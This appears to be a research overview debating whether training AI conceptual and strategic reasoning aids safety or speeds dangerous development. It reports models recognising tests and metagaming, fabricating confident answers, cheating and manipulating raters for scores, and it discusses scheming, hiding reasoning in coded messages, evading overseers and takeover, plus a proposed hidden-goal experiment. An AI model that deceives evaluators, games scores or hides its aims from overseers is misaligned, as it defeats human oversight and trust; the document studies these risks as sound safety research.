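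The card also includes a test of whether the model uncritically reports flawed results, which is close to a planted-flaw test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeats this test and adds others for overconfidence and lazy investigation. Opus 5 did better than earlier Claude models on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, but in a surprising number of cases it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8 while being more accurate overall. Accuracy and fabrication can both rise if a model attempts more questions instead of admitting ignorance, so a developer needs to measure them separately.

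Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated far more often than earlier models, and that its internal processing could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related habit, metagaming, in which a model considers in its written reasoning how it will be graded. An obvious sycophancy test, such as a bad poem followed by "I wrote this", may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary conversations.

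To reduce this problem, a developer can build tests from real conversations and write some of them only after training. OpenAI added a note to its card identifying the alignment tests it built after training. In the same note, it warns that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The attribution and rewriting tests work equally well on questions that nobody can answer, because they require only that a verdict stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Planted flaws also work if experts can agree on the flaw, because the tester puts the mistake there. Empty objections work too, since "Are you sure?" gives a model little reason to change its view of utilitarianism.

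These tests can reveal bad judgement, but a model with bad judgement can still pass them. For example, Claude Opus 4 rated the faulty Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 without being told who had written it. If it gave the same rating whichever author it was told, it would pass the attribution test and be wrong every time.

Tests that depend on experts or fresh judges are less reliable. The LMCA experts rated objections fairly consistently, but a trained model may learn to exploit weaknesses that experts share. Agreement among several model judges is even weaker evidence, because the models learned from much of the same writing.

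The calculation in the first table requires an answer key because it counts the wrong answers that raters approved. Developers have no such key for philosophical questions, so they can't tell whether a model that changed its mind about personal identity moved towards the truth, or whether its 70 per cent confidence in a moral theory was justified.

The best available substitute is to measure false approval on questions that have known answers but are hard for the raters to check, such as what a difficult philosophical text claims or what a particular decision theory recommends. If false approval rises on these questions, the developer has good reason to distrust the same model's essays on ethics. If it doesn't rise, the essays could still have become more misleading, because a model may argue honestly on the kinds of questions that had an answer key in training and still try to please raters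 on others.

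## Whether to improve these skills on purpose

Even if a training method passed these tests, researchers would have to decide whether to use it. The skills an AI needs to find flaws in a safety plan could also help it speed up AI development or evade the people overseeing it.

### The order in which abilities arrive

Once models can do the work of reducing AI risk as well as human experts, they may produce far more of it than people do unaided. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a lot depends on whether this happens before or after AIs gain high-risk abilities. Much of the work involves reasoning about systems more capable than any human, which have no precedent, and some decisions may have to be right the first time. Redwood Research argues in *A basic case for accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* that making AI safe therefore requires especially strong conceptual reasoning.

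Some invented dates show what is at stake.

| | AIs can take over safety research | Dangerous abilities arrive | Head start for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Month 40 | Month 36 | −4 months |
| Training mainly helps safety | Month 30 | Month 33 | 3 months |
| Training helps both equally | Month 30 | Month 26 | −4 months |

In the second row, the training puts the two events in the safer order, but people have three fewer months to prepare. In the third, the training doesn't change the order, and people have ten fewer months. Supporters expect an outcome like the second row, and critics fear one like the third.

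In MATS's description of his fellowship, Oesterheld acknowledges that many of the skills AI needs for important work also cause AI risk, and that companies train them anyway. He wants to concentrate on skills that default training would neglect or damage through sycophancy.

### Handing over to weaker AIs

Greenblatt and Stastny give a different reason in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They consider a developer that is short of time and lets AIs do virtually all the work of building safe successors, dealing with outside threats and choosing a strategy. They think doing this in a rush would be hugely risky and would much rather have more time. If the developer has to do it, they advise handing the work to AIs that are only slightly more capable than it requires.

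Weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, which means to secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. But an AI that is only just capable enough at programming and experiments may have poor judgement on questions where nobody can check the answer. Better conceptual reasoning would let the developer hand the work over to a weaker model instead of building a stronger and more dangerous one.

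The first AIs would not need to be perfect. Greenblatt and Stastny hope that reasonably wise and well-intentioned AIs would make their successors wiser and better intentioned. They tentatively estimate a chance of over 90 per cent that AIs with a good start and about a month's lead over other threats would manage the risks. This estimate assumes the good start, and most of their analysis assumes that other methods have already dealt with scheming.

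According to a sympathetic summary of their argument, people couldn't just check the AIs' work because that would be too slow. Suppose a rival will reach a dangerous level in three months, and dealing with it safely requires 25 to 125 years of conceptual progress. The work would have to go 100 to 500 times faster than usual, but if people had to understand and approve each step, even methods such as debate might speed it up only tenfold.

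According to the same summary, the plan depends on how the company responds. A company that stops at a smaller model because its reasoning is already good enough gets the safety benefit. One that keeps training until a fixed date ends up with a model as large as it would have had anyway, but better at reasoning, perhaps including about how to evade its overseers. If the company never hands over, human checking remains the bottleneck and the extra skill mainly adds risk.

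### AIs that advise waiting

Wei Dai proposes a less ambitious goal in *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*. AIs that are good at strategy might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more capable AIs, is still too dangerous. They could then help people arrange a pause. Greenblatt and Stastny's approach needs AIs that can do the safety work, but Dai's could succeed with AIs that only recognise they can't do it yet.

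Dai previously focused on improving AIs' philosophical competence, so that aligned AIs (ones that pursue the aims people intend) could help align the next generation. He now thinks this may be too hard. Like philosophy, strategy offers little feedback and relies on human evaluation, but it has clearer aims and builds on simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train. He warns that training AIs in strategy could backfire if they are misaligned, because better strategy would help them take over.

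One reader of Dai's proposal objected that many people already understand why building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the power to coordinate the world, and that better advice wouldn't give them that power. Another worried that developers would train AIs to stop giving accurate warnings about the risks. A third suggested that coordination might be easier if AI advisers gave reasoning that rival groups could check and trust. Such advisers would require auditing and new institutions as well as more capable models.

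In July 2026, a critic of the wider approach added that AI companies will have the most capable models and can use them to argue against a pause. Shared advisers might help, but nobody seems to have explained how to get companies to use them.

### Speeding up AI development

The same critic's main objection is that many of the same weaknesses in current models hold back both AI development and AI safety, such as poor judgement on messy problems and unreliability where there is no known answer. Fixing them would speed up AI development and leave everybody less time. Campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new safety idea and developing ways to verify how countries use their computing power all take time, and better AI reasoning may not make them much faster.

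Aiming at a narrow skill may not help, because training often has broader effects than intended. The critic points out that training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get better answers, also helped inspire today's reasoning models. *Define measure and improve reasoning qualities*, by weyxie, supports improving reasoning but finds no explanation of why the current projects would favour safety over danger. It proposes looking for qualities of reasoning that would.

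Supporters of automating safety research offer the partial answer that conceptual skill should help safety research more than AI development. AI developers can often try a change and see whether a score goes up, while safety researchers more often have to rely on argument.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a commentary by an OpenAI employee, reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics quoted in the commentary say METR's study lacks rigour because it is heavily redacted, and they attribute much of the progress to spending on computing power. If METR is right, AI development is speeding up without needing better conceptual reasoning first.

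As AI speeds up the easy parts of research, however, judgement could become the bottleneck. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which researchers spend 10 deciding what to try. Halving those 10 hours saves 5 per cent of the total. If AI has already cut the other 90 hours to 10, the project takes 20 hours and the same improvement saves 25 per cent. Conceptual training could therefore have little effect on AI development today and a large effect later.

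*Anti-Slop Interventions?* argues against a related worry, that almost anything safety researchers publish could turn out to be harmful. It starts from the premise that language models already help to build their successors. If so, a new training method should be judged by how much it adds to an acceleration that is already happening. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months of acceleration conceptual training would add.

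### Can the work succeed without helping AI companies?

Some supporters doubt that a small research group could speed up AI development, since companies have already spent billions looking for improvements. The July critic replies that it is hard to believe all of the following at once:

- A small group can greatly improve conceptual reasoning.
- Conceptual reasoning is also useful for AI development.
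- Companies have already found all the easy ways to speed up AI development.

If the first two are true, the group has found an easy improvement that the companies missed, which contradicts the third.

The best reply is that companies neglect skills that are hard to check or sell, so easy improvements may remain in philosophy long after they have run out in coding. A small group could therefore plausibly succeed. But the reply resolves the contradiction only if philosophy has little to do with AI development, which is in dispute. Even a method that worked only on philosophy could cause problems later, because a company could reuse it with data about research decisions. A method that needs only a few hundred expert ratings, as the conceptual judge did, would be easy to copy.

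The critic would reconsider if someone showed that training can improve a narrow skill without a mechanism that also works for other skills. Until then, the critic wants researchers to invite outside criticism and decide in advance how they will handle dangerous findings. Another online suggestion is to build tools that help groups of people think strategically, instead of making AIs better strategists.

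### Whether trust is the tighter limit

An AI that can do excellent safety research is of little use if nobody can trust it to try to do it well. The July critic expects trust to be a harder problem than capability, because models can still be sycophantic and dishonest, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. If so, working directly on trustworthiness would help at least as much as improving conceptual reasoning, with less risk of speeding up AI development.

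*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives some support for this. In the lectures it presents, Christiano argues that current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Such a model could use better reasoning to make a misleading safety case more convincing.

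If success requires AIs to be both trustworthy and skilled, the less likely of the two deserves more attention. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they will be trustworthy enough and an 80 per cent chance that they will be skilled enough. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 16 per cent. Adding 10 percentage points to the first figure would raise that chance to 24 per cent, while adding 10 to the second would raise it to only 18. Improving skill could still be the better choice if it were much easier.

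Some work on trust can already proceed without better philosophers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the behaviour and largely preserved the models' general ability. They also worked on a benchmark not used to develop them and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

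But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. A model that praises a weak safety argument because the author is proud of it is harder to correct, since the attribution test can reveal the bias but not which verdict was right. In such cases, an assistant's trustworthiness depends partly on its conceptual skill.

Another reply draws on Greenblatt and Stastny's argument. They regard trust and skill as separate requirements, but if better conceptual reasoning lets a developer use a weaker model, it also makes the trust problem easier. To show that conceptual reasoning should come first, supporters would still need to compare how much each kind of work achieves for the same effort, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

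The critic also expects conceptual ability to improve anyway, either because models get larger or because companies train them to have better research judgement. The steady rise in scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index makes this plausible. Supporters can answer that timing matters, since conceptual ability that arrives a year after dangerous abilities may be too late to help. Neither side can yet say when default training would produce AIs that are good enough at conceptual reasoning.

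### Weak reasoning as a safeguard

The newest objection, from *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, November 2026), is that today's AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and that their poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming. For example, a model might have learned to chase high scores without working out that its developers would want to remove this habit. A more reflective model might realise this and start to hide the habit.

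If so, stronger conceptual reasoning could lead AIs to scheme sooner, when their other abilities were weaker. People would then get less help from AIs that were still safe, and on narrower tasks. That would conflict with Greenblatt and Stastny's plan, which relies on weaker models being safer.

According to williawa, Redwood's case for acceleration described scheming as "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but Redwood expected the benefit to safety to be greater. Another defence is that a schemer also has to hide its reasoning, perhaps by putting coded messages in its text, and conceptual training might not help much with that. This bears on whether a model could scheme successfully, but williawa's objection is largely about whether it would start to scheme at all. Nobody seems to have published a reply to williawa.

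### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

Researchers could test whether training a model on philosophical argument also makes it better at AI research. They would start with four copies of an open model and train one on expert ratings of philosophical arguments, one on the same number of ratings of something unrelated, such as restaurant reviews, and one on AI research tasks. The fourth would get no extra training.

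All four models would then judge new philosophical arguments and look for flaws in safety plans that experts had already examined. They would also attempt two kinds of AI research. In the first, a program would score the result, for example by measuring how quickly a small model learns. In the second, the models would predict which of two proposed experiments would be more useful, and researchers would run both to check.

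| Result, compared with the restaurant-review copy | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Philosophical training improves safety judgement but not AI research | The training favours safety |
| Philosophical training improves both by similar amounts | The dual-use objection applies to this method |
| Philosophical training improves only philosophy | The skill is too narrow to help with either |
| AI research training improves philosophy and safety judgement just as much | Default training may be enough |

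A small study could easily miss an effect. Detecting a rise in success from 40 to 45 per cent with reasonable reliability would take about 1,500 independent attempts per model. The researchers should also repeat the test on larger models, where skills may carry over differently, and in settings where AIs do most of the routine work, because judgement may matter more there.

A second experiment could test williawa's objection. Researchers would train a model to have a hidden goal that conflicts with its instructions, then give one copy conceptual training and another unrelated training. Both copies would get opportunities to pursue the goal secretly. If the first copy hid its goal more often, that would support the objection. However, a planted goal may affect a model differently from one that arises by accident in ordinary training.

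Neither experiment could show whether a company would respond to better reasoning by stopping at a smaller model, or how much a few extra months would help people negotiating a pause. People who agree on every result could still disagree about whether to improve these skills on purpose, because some trust the companies more or have more hope for a pause.
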